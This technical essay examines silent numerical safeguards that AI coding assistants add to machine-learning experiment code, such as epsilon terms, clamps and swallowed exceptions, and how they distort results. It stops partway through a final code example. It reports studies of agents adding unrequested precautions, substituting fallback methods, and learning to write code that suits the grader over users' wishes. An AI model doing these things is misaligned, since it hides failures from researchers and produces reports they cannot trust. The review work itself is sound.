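# Silent numerical safeguards in machine-learning code written by AI assistants: how they distort experiments and how to review for them

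## What a silent safeguard is and how it can distort an experiment

Many machine-learning researchers now let an AI model write the code for their experiments. These assistants, whether they suggest single lines or work alone as agents, often add code that nobody asked for to prevent crashes, such as a small constant in a denominator, a cap on a value, or a handler that catches an error and carries on. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-generated code, describes the general pattern as code that fails quietly while appearing to work. In an experiment, the program's output is the finding, so a line that keeps the program running can also change the finding or hide the mistake that made it wrong.

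A single division is enough to show this. The three Python functions below all divide a by b.

```python
def ratio_strict(a, b):
    return a / b

def ratio_eps(a, b):
    return a / (b + 1e-8)

def ratio_catch(a, b):
    try:
        return a / b
    except ZeroDivisionError:
        return 0.0
```

Suppose that a is the number of test questions a model answered correctly, b is the number of questions in the test, and a bug in the loading code leaves b at zero. With `ratio_strict`, the program stops and prints the line where it failed, so the experimenter loses the run but knows where to look. With `ratio_eps`, the result depends on a. If a is 3, the function returns 300,000,000, which anyone would notice in a table, though perhaps not if a later line had capped it at 1. If a is also zero, as it would be with an empty question file, the function returns 0. `ratio_catch` returns 0 whatever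 a is. Some models do fail every question of a hard test, so the experimenter may well record an accuracy of zero and move on.

Even `ratio_strict` gives this protection only for ordinary Python numbers. With NumPy, a library for numerical arrays, the same division prints a warning and continues. With PyTorch, the library researchers use for much of their machine-learning code, the division doesn't even print a warning, and the handler in `ratio_catch` never runs because the division raises no error. This happens because of how computers represent numbers.

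### Floating-point numbers, NaN and gradients

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction, as in scientific notation, with a fixed number of bits for each. The 32-bit format holds about 7 decimal digits and the 64-bit format about 16, according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026). Many models run in 16-bit formats to save memory. Most real numbers fall between two representable ones, so the computer rounds. The largest relative error from rounding one number is the rounding unit, which is about 6e-8 (0.00000006) in 32-bit and 5e-4 in the standard 16-bit format. Adding a term much smaller than this, relative to the other number, leaves that number unchanged. In 32-bit arithmetic 1 + 1e-8 is exactly 1, which is why the constant in `ratio_eps` has no effect when b is near 1, although it changes the result greatly when b is near zero.

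Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, so it uses a different order from an ordinary processor. The discrepancy is usually tiny, but it can build up over long sums. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues, 2025) shows a sum that comes to 799.969 on an ordinary processor and 794.618 on a GPU.

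Each format also has a limited range. Overflow happens when a result is too large for the format. In PyTorch's example, a program computes the length of the vector (1e20, 1e20) in 32-bit. The answer, about 1.4e20, would fit, but the squares computed along the way do not, so the program returns Inf, the code for a value too large to represent. Underflow happens when a result is so close to zero that it becomes zero or loses digits. The standard 16-bit format rounds 1e-8 to zero, so `ratio_eps` would still divide by zero there. Some operations, such as 0/0, Inf − Inf or the square root of −1, have no sensible result, and the computer returns NaN, "not a number".

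The word "exception" has two meanings here. In Python, an exception is an error that stops the program unless some code catches it. In IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all hardware follows for floating-point arithmetic, an exception is an event such as overflow or division by zero. The standard prescribes a default result, such as Inf or NaN, and the calculation continues with it. The standard also specifies status flags, so that a program can check afterwards which exceptions occurred. NVIDIA states that its GPUs, which train many machine-learning models, have no status flag for overflow or underflow and cannot interrupt a program when a floating-point exception occurs.

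A NaN can then spread through gradients. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the model's weights, and each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. PyTorch computes the gradient by recording every operation used to calculate the loss, then working backwards through the record with the chain rule, as PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains.

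Suppose one example in a batch of 64 produces 0/0, so its loss is NaN. Nearly any arithmetic with a NaN gives NaN, so the average loss of the batch and the gradient of the weights involved are also NaN. The training step subtracts a multiple of that gradient from the weights, which then become NaN. From the next batch on, the model outputs NaN for every input. Python raises no error, so the training loop runs to its end. *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, in the manual of the reinforcement-learning library Stable-Baselines3, warns of this. PyTorch has an optional check that raises an error when the backward computation produces a NaN, but PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd.anomaly_mode* reserves it for debugging because it slows the program down.

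A NaN that spreads through a calculation is visible in the end, but a NaN can also vanish on the way. *FlowFPX* (Allred, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes operations that "kill" a NaN. These are usually comparisons, since "less than" and "greater than" are both false when one side is NaN. Its example is a loop that looks for the largest number in the list 1, 5, NaN, 4 and replaces its current best unless the new number is less than or equal to it. After reaching 5, the loop takes NaN as the new best because "NaN ≤ 5" is false, then takes 4 because "4 ≤ NaN" is also false. It returns 4 instead of 5, with no sign that the list held a NaN. Similarly, an evaluation that counts an answer as harmful when its score exceeds 0.5 will count an answer with a NaN score as harmless.

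### Three tests

A silent safeguard is code that nobody specified, that keeps a program running or a value in range, and that leaves no visible record when it acts. A reviewer can ask of any suspicious line whether anyone specified it, whether it acts on this data, and whether it leaves a record.

A safeguard counts as specified if it appears in the request to the assistant, the research plan or the published method. For example, the published formula for the Adam optimizer has a small constant in the denominator, and code that left it out would be wrong. A reviewer who deletes every safeguard will therefore break correct code. Safeguards can also be good practice, and PyTorch advises users whose work is sensitive to Inf and NaN to test for these values explicitly and to consider rescaling or limiting extreme inputs.

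Whether a safeguard acts depends on the run, so you cannot tell from the code alone. A small constant in a denominator acts if it changes the result by more than rounding would. A clamp, which replaces any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit, acts if at least one value is outside that range. An error handler acts if it catches an error. A clamp at ±10 may never act on a small model but act thousands of times on a larger one, so a safeguard's inactivity in one experiment is weak evidence that it will be inactive in the next.

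What counts as a record is more debatable. *beware llms pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a typical example, a function that queries a database and, if the query fails, logs a warning and returns 0. The warning is technically a record, but the code that receives the 0 has no way to distinguish a stored 0 from a dropped connection, and in an experiment with tens of thousands of log lines perhaps nobody will read the warning. A stricter standard seems more useful here, under which a record counts if someone who sees only the results can learn that the safeguard acted, and how often. The database function is silent by that standard, despite its warning. The natural way to meet the standard is to report a firing count, the number of times a safeguard altered a value or caught an error, separately for each experimental condition.

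A safeguard is usually ordinary good practice if the experimenter specified it, if it reports how many times it was triggered, or if it never acts on the data at hand.

### Four ways to distort a result

The plainest way a silent safeguard distorts an experiment is by changing a value, as when the 0 from `ratio_catch` enters an average as if the program had measured it. A safeguard can also replace a whole method. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, the software engineer Goedecke describes asking an assistant to group wiki pages by topic, which would normally be done with an established clustering algorithm called the Louvain method. He complains that assistants usually add a fallback to such programs, a simpler method for when the intended one fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. Someone who then benchmarks the program may be scoring the alphabetical grouping instead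 of the Louvain method. Goedecke thinks this does the most harm in prototyping, where people try out an idea and look at the score without reading the code line by line. A good deal of research is done this way.

A safeguard can also change the gradient, and so what the model learns. A clamp returns the same limit for every input beyond that limit, so the gradient there is zero and training gets no signal. A post in the PyTorch forum thread *Exluding torch.clamp() from backpropagation (as tf.stop_gradient in tensorflow)* shows this with a model that has a single weight. The model should learn to output 5, and a clamp holds its output between 4 and 6. The weight starts at 0.96, which gives an output of 0.96. The clamp turns this into 4, the loss is 1 and the gradient is 0. After a hundred steps, none of these numbers has changed. When the poster let the gradient pass through the clamp unchanged,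 the model reached 5. An experimenter who saw only the flat loss curve could easily conclude that the model can't learn the task.

Other safeguards change which cases count. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and 200 of its 400 wrong answers are too garbled for the program to read. If the code skips those answers, the accuracy rises from 60% to 600/800, or 75%. This is harder to spot than a false zero because every remaining value is correct. Turning NaN into 0, as one answer in the forum thread *Can I make zero-division in pytorch return torch.inf instead of NaNs?* suggests, has the reverse effect because it keeps a case with no valid measurement in the average and pulls the average towards zero.

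The last kind of distortion hides a failure without changing the numbers. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) distinguishes crash bugs, which stop or hang the program, from silent bugs, which make it behave wrongly without any error. A swallowed exception, one that the program catches and neither raises again nor reports in its results, turns a crash bug into a silent one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working AI agent system, describes an audit program that ran a series of checks and counted those with the status "fail". Many of the checks had crashed and had the status "error" instead, so the audit did not count them and printed "all invariants hold".

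Many bugs are silent even without a safeguard to hide them. Among the 397 numerical bugs in GPU programs that Rathnasuriya and colleagues collected from GitHub, 45.6% showed up as error messages, 45.1% only as wrong results and the rest as slow execution. The true share of silent bugs is probably higher, because the sample came from reports that developers had already closed and so excludes bugs that nobody noticed. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a tool for testing PyTorch models, found that most of the silent bugs in two small collections lay outside the model. Examples include a running loss that the code never resets and inputs and labels that it shuffles independently. The code that loads data and adds up scores therefore deserves at least as much of a reviewer's attention as the model.

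### Bug, noise or confound

A bug is code that does something other than what its author intended. The zero in b is a bug, but the handler that hides it may not be, because it does what it was written to do. Noise is error that varies by chance and averages out over more runs or more data, like the small rounding differences between two runs of the same program. A confound is a factor other than the one under study that differs between the conditions and can account for the measured difference. More data does not remove the systematic error a confound causes, which would be there even in an infinitely large study, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*.

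Where a silent safeguard acts mostly determines which of these effects it produces. Suppose an experiment measures how often a model succeeds under two conditions, A and B, and a safeguard turns some successes into failures. If the true success rate in a condition is p and the safeguard changes a fraction f of the successes, the measured rate is p(1 − f).

| | True rates, A and B | Successes spoiled, A and B | Measured rates, A and B | True difference | Measured difference |
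|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts equally | 80%, 60% | 10%, 10% | 72%, 54% | 20 points | 18 points |
| Acts only in A | 80%, 60% | 25%, 0% | 60%, 60% | 20 points | 0 points |
| Acts only in B | 70%, 70% | 0%, 20% | 70%, 56% | 0 points | 14 points |

When f is the same in both conditions, the difference between them is multiplied by 1 − f, so it shrinks but keeps its direction. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same effect in medical trials, where errors in recording who responded make a treatment look weaker than it is if they are equally common in both arms and independent of other errors. The distortion is more serious when f differs between conditions, because the safeguard can then erase a true effect or create a false one. A larger sample narrows the error bars but does not correct this bias.

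A safeguard can easily act more in one condition than in another, because what the experimenter varies is often what triggers it. Amplifying a signal inside a model pushes more values past a clamp. Switching off part of a model can leave a denominator near zero. Harder questions produce more garbled answers for the program to skip. An epidemiologist would call these cases differential misclassification or selection bias and reserve "confounding" for a factor that the treatment does not itself cause. Experimenters usually use the word more broadly, and the broader sense is the one that matters for a reviewer, who needs to know whether something other than the idea under test explains the gap.

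People produced such confounds long before AI wrote their code. PPO and TRPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train a model by rewarding what it does. As published, they differ in how they keep each update small. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) found that the standard PPO program also rescaled rewards and observations and clamped both, usually to between −10 and 10. The PPO paper barely described these steps or left them out. Anyone who compared the two programs was therefore comparing the extra steps as well as the update rules. The study compared both programs with a version of PPO that lacked the extra steps, and found that PPO needed many of them to reach the performance originally reported for it.

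## Judging how likely the code is to contain silent safeguards

Most programs contain some safeguards, whether a person or an AI wrote them. When deciding how long to spend reviewing AI-written code, it helps to know how often such code contains silent safeguards and whether a person's code would contain fewer. So far, researchers have counted exception handlers and fallbacks in ordinary software, but there is much less evidence about numerical safeguards in machine-learning code.

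### The AIRA audit

William Parris's *AIRA* lists 15 checks and provides a program that scans Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files for 13 of them. A human reader must do the other two. The scanner applies fixed rules to the parsed code, so it gives the same answer every time. Several of the checks look for patterns that would matter in an experiment: a function that reports success after a failure, a handler that suppresses exceptions, fallbacks throughout a program, start-up code that catches an error and continues, and a return value such as None that could mean either "nothing there" or "the lookup failed".

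Parris first scanned six company systems that developers were building with AI tools. The scanner reported 4,120 findings in 1,643 files. The largest group, 1,239 findings, concerned exceptions that the code caught too broadly or swallowed. This audit had no human-written code for comparison. Parris had also designed the checks after watching AI tools at work in the same environment, so the scanner was likely to report many findings there.

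A pilot study compared 300 files from coding agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) with 300 files from repositories last changed before 2022. The agents' files averaged 0.267 high-severity findings per file, against 0.203 for the human files. Most of the difference came from JavaScript. In Python the two groups were nearly equal, at 0.11 and 0.12. In TypeScript the human code looked worse, but Parris noticed that 22 of its 32 high-severity findings came from a single file.

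Because the human files in the pilot came from only 21 repositories, Parris collected a new set and repeated the comparison with 955 files on each side. The AI-attributed files came from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. Parris matched them with human files of the same language and similar size, taking at most four human files from any repository. The AI-attributed files averaged 0.435 high-severity findings per file and the human files 0.242, a ratio of 1.8. This time the AI-attributed files had the higher average in all three languages. Python had the largest ratio, at 2.27 (0.293 against 0.129).

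The counts of failures for individual checks are more useful to a reviewer than the total.

| Check | AI-attributed files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions caught too broadly or swallowed | 263 | 185 |
| Safety checks relaxed outside production | 23 | 13 |
| Background tasks that nothing supervises | 80 | 96 |
| Degraded output presented as reliable | 43 | 45 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
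| Ambiguous empty return values | 30 | 32 |

Exception handling accounts for nearly all of the excess, while fallback counts are about equal. The fallback counts are decent evidence about the kinds of fallback that the scanner's fixed rules can find, but weak evidence about substituted methods. The scanner would have trouble recognising a fallback like Goedecke's alphabetical grouping, which may need only an ordinary if-statement. So although the counts seem to contradict the common complaint, which Goedecke shares, that assistants add fallbacks everywhere, they don't rule it out.

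The ratio of 1.8 also needs careful interpretation, because Parris assigned severity by rules of thumb. In the company audit, 11 of the 13 automated checks each gave all their findings the same severity, so "high" mostly indicates which check a file failed. Fallback findings in that audit were always low-severity, so the headline ratio probably leaves them out. Counting findings of every severity in the matched comparison gives totals of 1,196 and 914, a ratio of only 1.3.

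The exception counts give a rough base rate. Each file passes or fails each check, so the table presumably counts files. In that case, 28% of the AI-attributed files and 19% of the human files contained exception handling that the scanner flagged. If the files were independent, the 95% interval for the eight-point difference would run from about 4 to 12 points. At these rates, and again assuming independence, a ten-file project would have a 96% chance of containing at least one such handler if an assistant wrote it and an 88% chance if a person did. It is therefore worth searching for these handlers in either case, and knowing that an assistant wrote the code mainly raises the number a reviewer should expect to find.

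These rates have several problems. Parris proposed the hypothesis, wrote the scanner that tests it and ran the comparison, and an independent group might have written different rules. The limit of four files per repository can't have applied to the AI-attributed side, because its 955 files come from only 135 repositories, about seven each. A few careless projects could therefore strongly affect the results, and the true interval is wider than the one above. The Python ratio compares roughly 91 findings with 40, and one file in the pilot produced 22 findings by itself, so I would not rely on the ratio's exact size. Parris also did not match the files by what the software does, and agents may get more work on web services and scripts that use unreliable networks, where people write many handlers too.

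The biggest problem with using the 28% figure here is that the files are general software. A handler that keeps a website running when one request fails may be what its owner wanted, but the scanner can't detect that, or whether a handler ever runs. The figure is a rate of suspicious handlers in ordinary code and doesn't measure how many of them would distort an experiment.

### An AI reviewer that missed most of the findings

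Reading every handler is tedious, so a reviewer may want to ask another AI model to do it. Parris tried this by giving MiniMax-M2, a language model, some of the company code and instructions to apply the same checks. In three single files, which the model could read in full, the scanner recorded 22 failed checks, and the model agreed with 5 of them. The model passed two of the files completely, although the scanner had recorded seven failed checks in one and eight in the other.

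*AIRA* also gives a more dramatic ratio of 44 scanner findings to 1 model finding, which seems to come from a single folder where the scanner reported 222 findings and the model 5. That comparison is unfair because the model had to give one verdict per check, while the scanner could count many matching lines under the same check. Even the comparison of single files assumes the scanner is correct, though some of the handlers it flags may be fine in context. It also covers only one model with one prompt, and a stronger model with a better prompt might do much better. I take the result as a reason to run a fixed search for handlers as well, rather than rely on a model's report of "no problems found".

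### Most error handling goes untested

Reviewers usually can't rely on a project's tests to have exposed harmful handlers in code written by agents. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran the test suites of projects that had accepted agents' changes and recorded which of the new lines the tests executed. The 1,664 Python pull requests for which they obtained results included 1,356 lines of try-except code, and no test ran 81.0% of those lines.

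This is partly because agents' Python code is poorly tested in general. Tests also missed 63.1% of the assignments and 73.6% of the method calls. The gap is much larger in Java, where tests missed 86.0% of try-catch lines but only 16.1% of assignments, though there were only 43 try-catch lines in total. Error handling is harder to test than other code because the test has to trigger the error first, so human code may well show a similar gap. The study covers only agents' pull requests, so it can't show whether human code does better.

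Tests written by agents often add little coverage of the new code. Among Python pull requests that changed both code and tests, only 22.5% covered more of the new code than the existing tests already did. In most of the others, the agent had added tests, but they ran code other than the lines it had just written. When an assistant delivers an experiment with passing tests, a reviewer should therefore check whether any of them makes a handler run. If none does, the handler may first run during the experiment itself.

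### Guards against failures that cannot happen

The evidence so far concerns how much error handling the code contains. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants also add it when the situation gives them no reason to. It uses 200 pairs of programming tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in only one fact, which determines whether a certain precaution makes sense.

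In one of the pairs, the agent must replace an old way of counting the 1-bits in a number with Python's `bit_count` method, which was added in version 3.10. In one version of the task, the project supports only Python 3.10 or later, so an agent that wraps the new call as follows is guarding against something that cannot happen.

```python
try:
    n = bitmap.bit_count()
except AttributeError:
    n = bin(bitmap).count("1")
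```

In the other version, the file has a note that another tool copies this code and still uses Python 3.8, so the same fallback has a purpose.

Luo and colleagues ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI three times on each version of every task, for 9,600 runs in all. When the task contained the fact that made the precaution unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still took the precaution in 11.2% of runs, the lowest rate of the eight models, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 58.7%. Another AI model judged the runs and agreed with human experts on 96.5% of a sample of 200, so judging errors can't explain much of these rates.

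These figures cover many kinds of unnecessary precaution besides inserted guards, such as repeating a test, making a backup or asking the user to confirm a decision again. The paper does not break down the rate by kind, so the share of guards and fallbacks is unknown. The closest available estimate comes from the 50 tasks, a quarter of the benchmark, in which the project itself rules out the failure, as with `bit_count`. In 22 of these tasks, the typical unnecessary step is a check on values, a broad exception handler, a silent default or a fallback. The others involve precautions such as backups and file locks. Averaged over the eight models, agents took an unnecessary precaution in 30.2% of runs on these 50 tasks. They took the same precautions in 39.2% of runs when the project did not rule out the failure.

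The small gap between 30.2% and 39.2% suggests that agents add much of this protection by habit, whether or not the project calls for it. The paper acknowledges that the agents may instead have failed to notice the relevant fact, which was usually somewhere in the project's files, or to work out what it implied. They responded much more strongly in tasks where the user's instruction limited how much checking to do, and the rate fell from 78.5% to 26.4%.

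Researchers should probably worry most about guards against seemingly impossible failures, even though these guards look the most pointless. In an experiment, "impossible" usually means "impossible unless there is a bug". For instance, a probability cannot exceed 1 unless someone forgot to normalize. A guard against such a value has no effect in a correct program, but it hides the evidence when there is a bug.

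Such guards would often survive until review, since runs with unnecessary precautions still passed the task's tests 92.7% of the time. Luo and colleagues also asked 20 experienced developers to rate a sample of successful runs. Where the agent had guarded against a failure that the project ruled out, the developers would have accepted the work unchanged in 45% of cases, compared with 78% where it had not. Choosing a more capable model is no obvious remedy. Models that solved more tasks did not take fewer unnecessary precautions. If anything, they took more, although eight models are too few to establish this.

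### Does training reward code that does not crash?

Many people who complain about this kind of code blame the way companies train the models. On 9 October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote on X that he did not know what the labs were doing to the models during reinforcement learning, but that "they are mortally terrified of exceptions". Goedecke and the LessWrong post on guardrailing also suggest that training is a cause. Parris's Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis is that people who rate a model's code dislike a crash more than a plausible wrong answer, and that automatic graders often check little more than whether a script runs to the end. Training on such ratings would then favour code that catches its errors and returns something.

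How much an error handler raises a program's chance of earning a reward depends on the grader. Suppose a generated program runs into an error with probability p during grading and is otherwise correct. Without a handler, it crashes when the error occurs, so it earns the reward with probability 1 − p. With a handler that returns a default value, it also earns the reward when the grader accepts the default. If the grader accepts it with probability q, the handler raises the chance of a reward by pq. Let p be 5%. If the grader checks only whether the script finishes, q is 1 and the handler adds five percentage points. If the grader compares the output with the right answer, q is close to zero and the handler adds almost nothing.

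This leaves out agents' ability to run their code before they submit it. A crash then gives the agent an error message and a chance to fix the bug. If the agent would fix the bug with probability r, a handler that hides the bug completely helps the agent only when q is greater than r. Training with good tests and plenty of room for debugging could therefore even discourage such handlers. The hypothesis depends on graders being fairly easy to satisfy, and outsiders mostly don't know how the laboratories grade code.

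In another very common case, p is zero because the error never occurs during grading. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*. A silent fork is a point where an agent can either do what the task needs or take an excessive precaution, and the outcome is the same either way. For example, once the requested test has passed, the agent can submit its work or run the test again. In training runs with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the runs with excessive precautions passed 97.8% of the time and the other runs 96.5%, so a reward for passing would do almost nothing to separate them.

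Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability π(a|s) of each action a in a state s according to Q(s, a), the expected reward after taking that action. Each state contributes the sum over all actions of ∇π(a|s) · Q(s, a) to the update, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. If every action has the same expected reward c, this sum equals c times the gradient of the sum of the probabilities. The probabilities always sum to 1, so that gradient is zero, and the update neither encourages nor discourages the precaution.

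In code, then, a reward for passing tests neither encourages nor discourages a handler that never takes effect during grading. The reward can't have taught the model to write handlers in those cases, which counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, but it also can't remove the habit if the model learned it elsewhere. The model might have learned it from human code, which contains many swallowed exceptions, or from the human ratings that Parris has in mind. It might also have learned it on tasks where a handler did earn a reward, then applied it everywhere.

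Silent forks are only an analogy for inserted code, though. The excessive action was running tests at 310 of the 317 forks that Luo and colleagues examined, and neither option changed the project's files at 316 of the 317. The study also used 15 tasks to check for unwanted guard code, counting try blocks, type checks and clamps, among other things. The small model added none before the extra training. But only three of these tasks asked for new code, and the other twelve asked the agent to delete a file, so this is very weak evidence that models don't insert guards.

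The study is more informative about how hard such habits can be to remove. The researchers tried rewarding only runs that passed and contained no excessive precaution, but the rate of excess had not fallen after 12 rounds of training, because a run had to avoid excess at every fork to be rewarded. If a run passes through eight forks and the model has a 0.7 probability of avoiding excess at each, only about 6% of runs qualify. The model learns from comparisons between several runs of the same task, but in 71% of the groups where the instruction left the amount of checking open, every run got the same reward, so there was nothing to compare. Newer and larger models had the habit as well. When the instruction did not specify how much to check, four leading models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, checked excessively in 64% to 98% of runs. When it did, the range was 3% to 21%, which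 suggests that telling an assistant how much to check helps.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether models write code to suit the grader, using error handling as one of its test cases. The researchers generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world where the automatic grader gives higher scores to code with try-except blocks while users prefer code that fails immediately. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents describing the reverse. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each wrote try-except blocks.

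Suppose a model uses try-except in 70% of its programs when it believes the grader likes try-except and users don't, and in 40% when it believes the reverse. The 30-point difference is the effect of siding with the grader. The study expresses it in log-odds, as ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.4/0.6), or about 1.25, because a change from 95% to 99% would look negligible in percentage points. It used the same measure for two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and list comprehensions or loops. Before applying the method to real models, the researchers tested it on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the developer, and it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

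Højmark and colleagues then tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over the three features and 14 sets of programming tasks, the model sided increasingly with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against company leadership, changed comparatively little. So models can learn to write what they believe the grader wants, even against users' wishes, which supports one link in the hypothesis. But because the study planted the beliefs, it doesn't show whether real graders favour try-except blocks or whether models believe they do. The average over three features also doesn't show the effect for error handling alone.

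Højmark and colleagues chose these features because they regarded them as matters of style with no correct answer, which is reasonable for their purpose. But if researchers who study model behavior can treat try-except with a default value as a matter of taste, people who write graders may do so too, and then nothing in training would penalize the pattern.

I find the hypothesis plausible, especially for models trained with easy graders, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. One could test it by giving the same programming tasks to a model before and after reinforcement learning and counting the handlers it writes. Parris lists a version of this experiment as future work, comparing models before and after training on human feedback.

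### Programs that crash less often

Some evidence appears to point the other way. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write new C versions of ten standard Linux programs, including `grep`, `make` and `less`. The agent worked from the manuals and was not allowed to look at the existing source code. The researchers then used fuzz testing, feeding the programs large amounts of random or systematically altered input and watching for crashes and hangs. The new versions were typically as reliable as the standard ones and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to hang, for instance in an infinite loop.

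These fuzz-test results are a serious objection to the view that AI-written programs are fragile in general, since the human-written versions are mature programs with long histories of use. They are less of an objection to the claim that assistants write silent safeguards. A program that swallows an error and prints a wrong answer neither crashes nor hangs, so a fuzz test would count it as a success. If assistants did avoid crashes above all else, we would expect their programs to do well on this kind of test. To tell robust programs from ones that fail quietly, someone would have to give the AI-written and human-written versions the same malformed input and check whether the output was right.

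How the researchers worked may matter as much as the model. They extracted a checklist of required behavior from each manual, had the agent derive tests from it, and used a design document to set how the program should handle errors before the agent wrote any code. When the manual was ambiguous, a person decided. Much of the error handling in these programs was therefore specified, by the definition used here. Shafique and colleagues stress that the quality of the code depended heavily on the prompts and on supervision. I would expect more unspecified handlers in an experiment that someone produced in a hurry with a single request.

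### Epsilon terms and clamps

Epsilon terms and clamps are the numerical safeguards that matter most in research code, but none of these studies measures how often assistants add them to machine-learning code. AIRA has no check for either. ParanoiaEval includes range checks among its unnecessary precautions, but it covers general software and gives no separate rate for them. The silent-forks study would have counted a clamp as guard code, but only in its few tasks about guard code.

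Borrowing the rate for exception handlers instead would be risky. An assistant that has seen thousands of correct epsilon terms will presumably write them often, even without pressure to avoid crashes, and many will be part of the specified method. But a stray `1e-8` is much easier to overlook than a try-except block, and a scanner can't determine from the line alone whether the method calls for it. It is better for a reviewer to count the safeguards in the code at hand. A text search for `clamp`, `clip`, `nan_to_num`, `eps` and constants such as `1e-8` takes a minute, and the reviewer can then examine the hits that don't correspond to anything in the research plan or the published method.

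## Checking epsilon terms and clamps

A text search for constants and clamps may return dozens of lines, most of them probably harmless. For each line, the reviewer can usually work out with a little arithmetic which values would cause a problem, then print the actual values and compare.

### A constant in a denominator

Suppose the experimenter wants a/b and the code computes a/(b + e), where e is the epsilon term. The relative error is

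(a/(b + e) − a/b) / (a/b) = b/(b + e) − 1 = −e/(b + e).

The numerator cancels, so the error depends only on the size of b relative to e. The table gives the error for e = 1e-8 and the error of another common guard, which replaces b with e only when b is smaller than e.

| b | Error of a/(b + e) | Error of a/max(b, e) |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-4 | −0.01% | 0 |
| 1e-6 | −1% | 0 |
| 1e-8 | −50% | 0 |
| 1e-10 | −99% | −99% |

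To keep the error under 1%, b must be at least about 100 times e, and to keep it under 0.1%, about 1,000 times.

The error becomes a confound when b differs between conditions. Suppose the true ratio is 2 in both, but b is typically 1e-6 in condition A and 1e-8 in condition B. The computed ratio is 1.98 for A and 1.00 for B, and the experimenter sees a twofold effect that comes entirely from the constant.

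If b is a count, such as the number of questions in a test, e matters only when b is zero, so it is better to check explicitly that b is positive. If b can be negative, adding e can cause the division by zero it was meant to prevent. With e = 1e-8, the denominator is zero when b is −1e-8, and the quotient changes sign when b is −5e-9.

### Where the constant goes

Moving an epsilon term from inside a square root to outside it can shrink its effect by a factor of 10,000. At x = 0, sqrt(x + 1e-8) is 1e-4, while sqrt(x) + 1e-8 is 1e-8. If x is 1e-8 and the code divides by the root, the epsilon lowers the quotient by 29% when it is inside the root and by 0.01% when it is outside.

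Adding the constant outside the square root distorts the value less but doesn't protect the gradient. The derivative of sqrt(x) is 1/(2·sqrt(x)), which is infinite at zero, and adding a constant afterwards leaves it infinite. With the constant inside, the derivative at zero is a large but finite 5,000. If code computes a vector's length as the square root of a sum of squares, with the constant outside, an all-zero vector produces a NaN gradient because the chain rule multiplies the infinite derivative of the root by the zero derivative of the squares. A reviewer should therefore check both the size and the position of the constant against the published formula.

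### Constants that vanish

The standard 16-bit format rounds 1e-8 to zero because its smallest positive number is about 6e-8, so an epsilon term or lower clamp limit of 1e-8 gives no protection. The bfloat16 format, which many researchers use for training, has a much wider range and can represent 1e-8. The same line may therefore give protection on one machine but not on another. The reviewer needs to know the number format used at that line, which may differ from the format of the model's stored weights.

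Small constants can also be lost to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. Code for a yes-or-no classifier often needs both log(p) and log(1 − p), so it is natural to write `p.clamp(1e-8, 1 - 1e-8)`. The lower limit works, but the upper limit rounds to exactly 1, so a p of 1 passes through unchanged and log(1 − p) is minus infinity. A constant of 1e-6 would work on both sides, although neither logarithm could then fall below about −13.8.

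### Floors under logarithms

Evaluations of language models often average log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to an answer. Since log(0) is minus infinity, both assistants and people tend to write log(p + 1e-8) instead. The result cannot fall below log(1e-8), which is about −18.4 in natural logarithms.

The floor does little harm if p is usually around 0.1, but it can hide the difference between rare events. Suppose one model gives a forbidden answer a probability of 1e-9 and another gives it 1e-13. The true log-probabilities are −20.7 and −29.9, but with the constant the program outputs −18.3 and −18.4. An experimenter would conclude that the models are equally unlikely to give the answer, though the second is 10,000 times less likely to give it.

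A clamp on p gives the same floor but a different gradient. The derivative of log(p + e) is 1/(p + e), which is never zero, whereas the derivative of a clamped logarithm is zero whenever p is below the limit. The epsilon version's advantage in training is smaller than these derivatives alone would indicate, because a language model doesn't adjust p directly. It produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The derivative of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is tiny. The table shows the product of the two derivatives for p = 1e-12.

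| Expression | Value | Gradient for p | Gradient for the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(p) | −27.6 | 1e12 | 1 |
| log(p + 1e-8) | −18.4 | 1e8 | 0.0001 |
| log(clamp(p, min=1e-8)) | −18.4 | 0 | 0 |

So the epsilon term removes 99.99% of the training signal for this answer, and the clamp removes all of it. Either way, the model learns almost nothing from the examples it gets most wrong.

It is usually possible to avoid the problem altogether by computing the log-probability from the logits. PyTorch's `log_softmax` does this without ever forming p.

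```python
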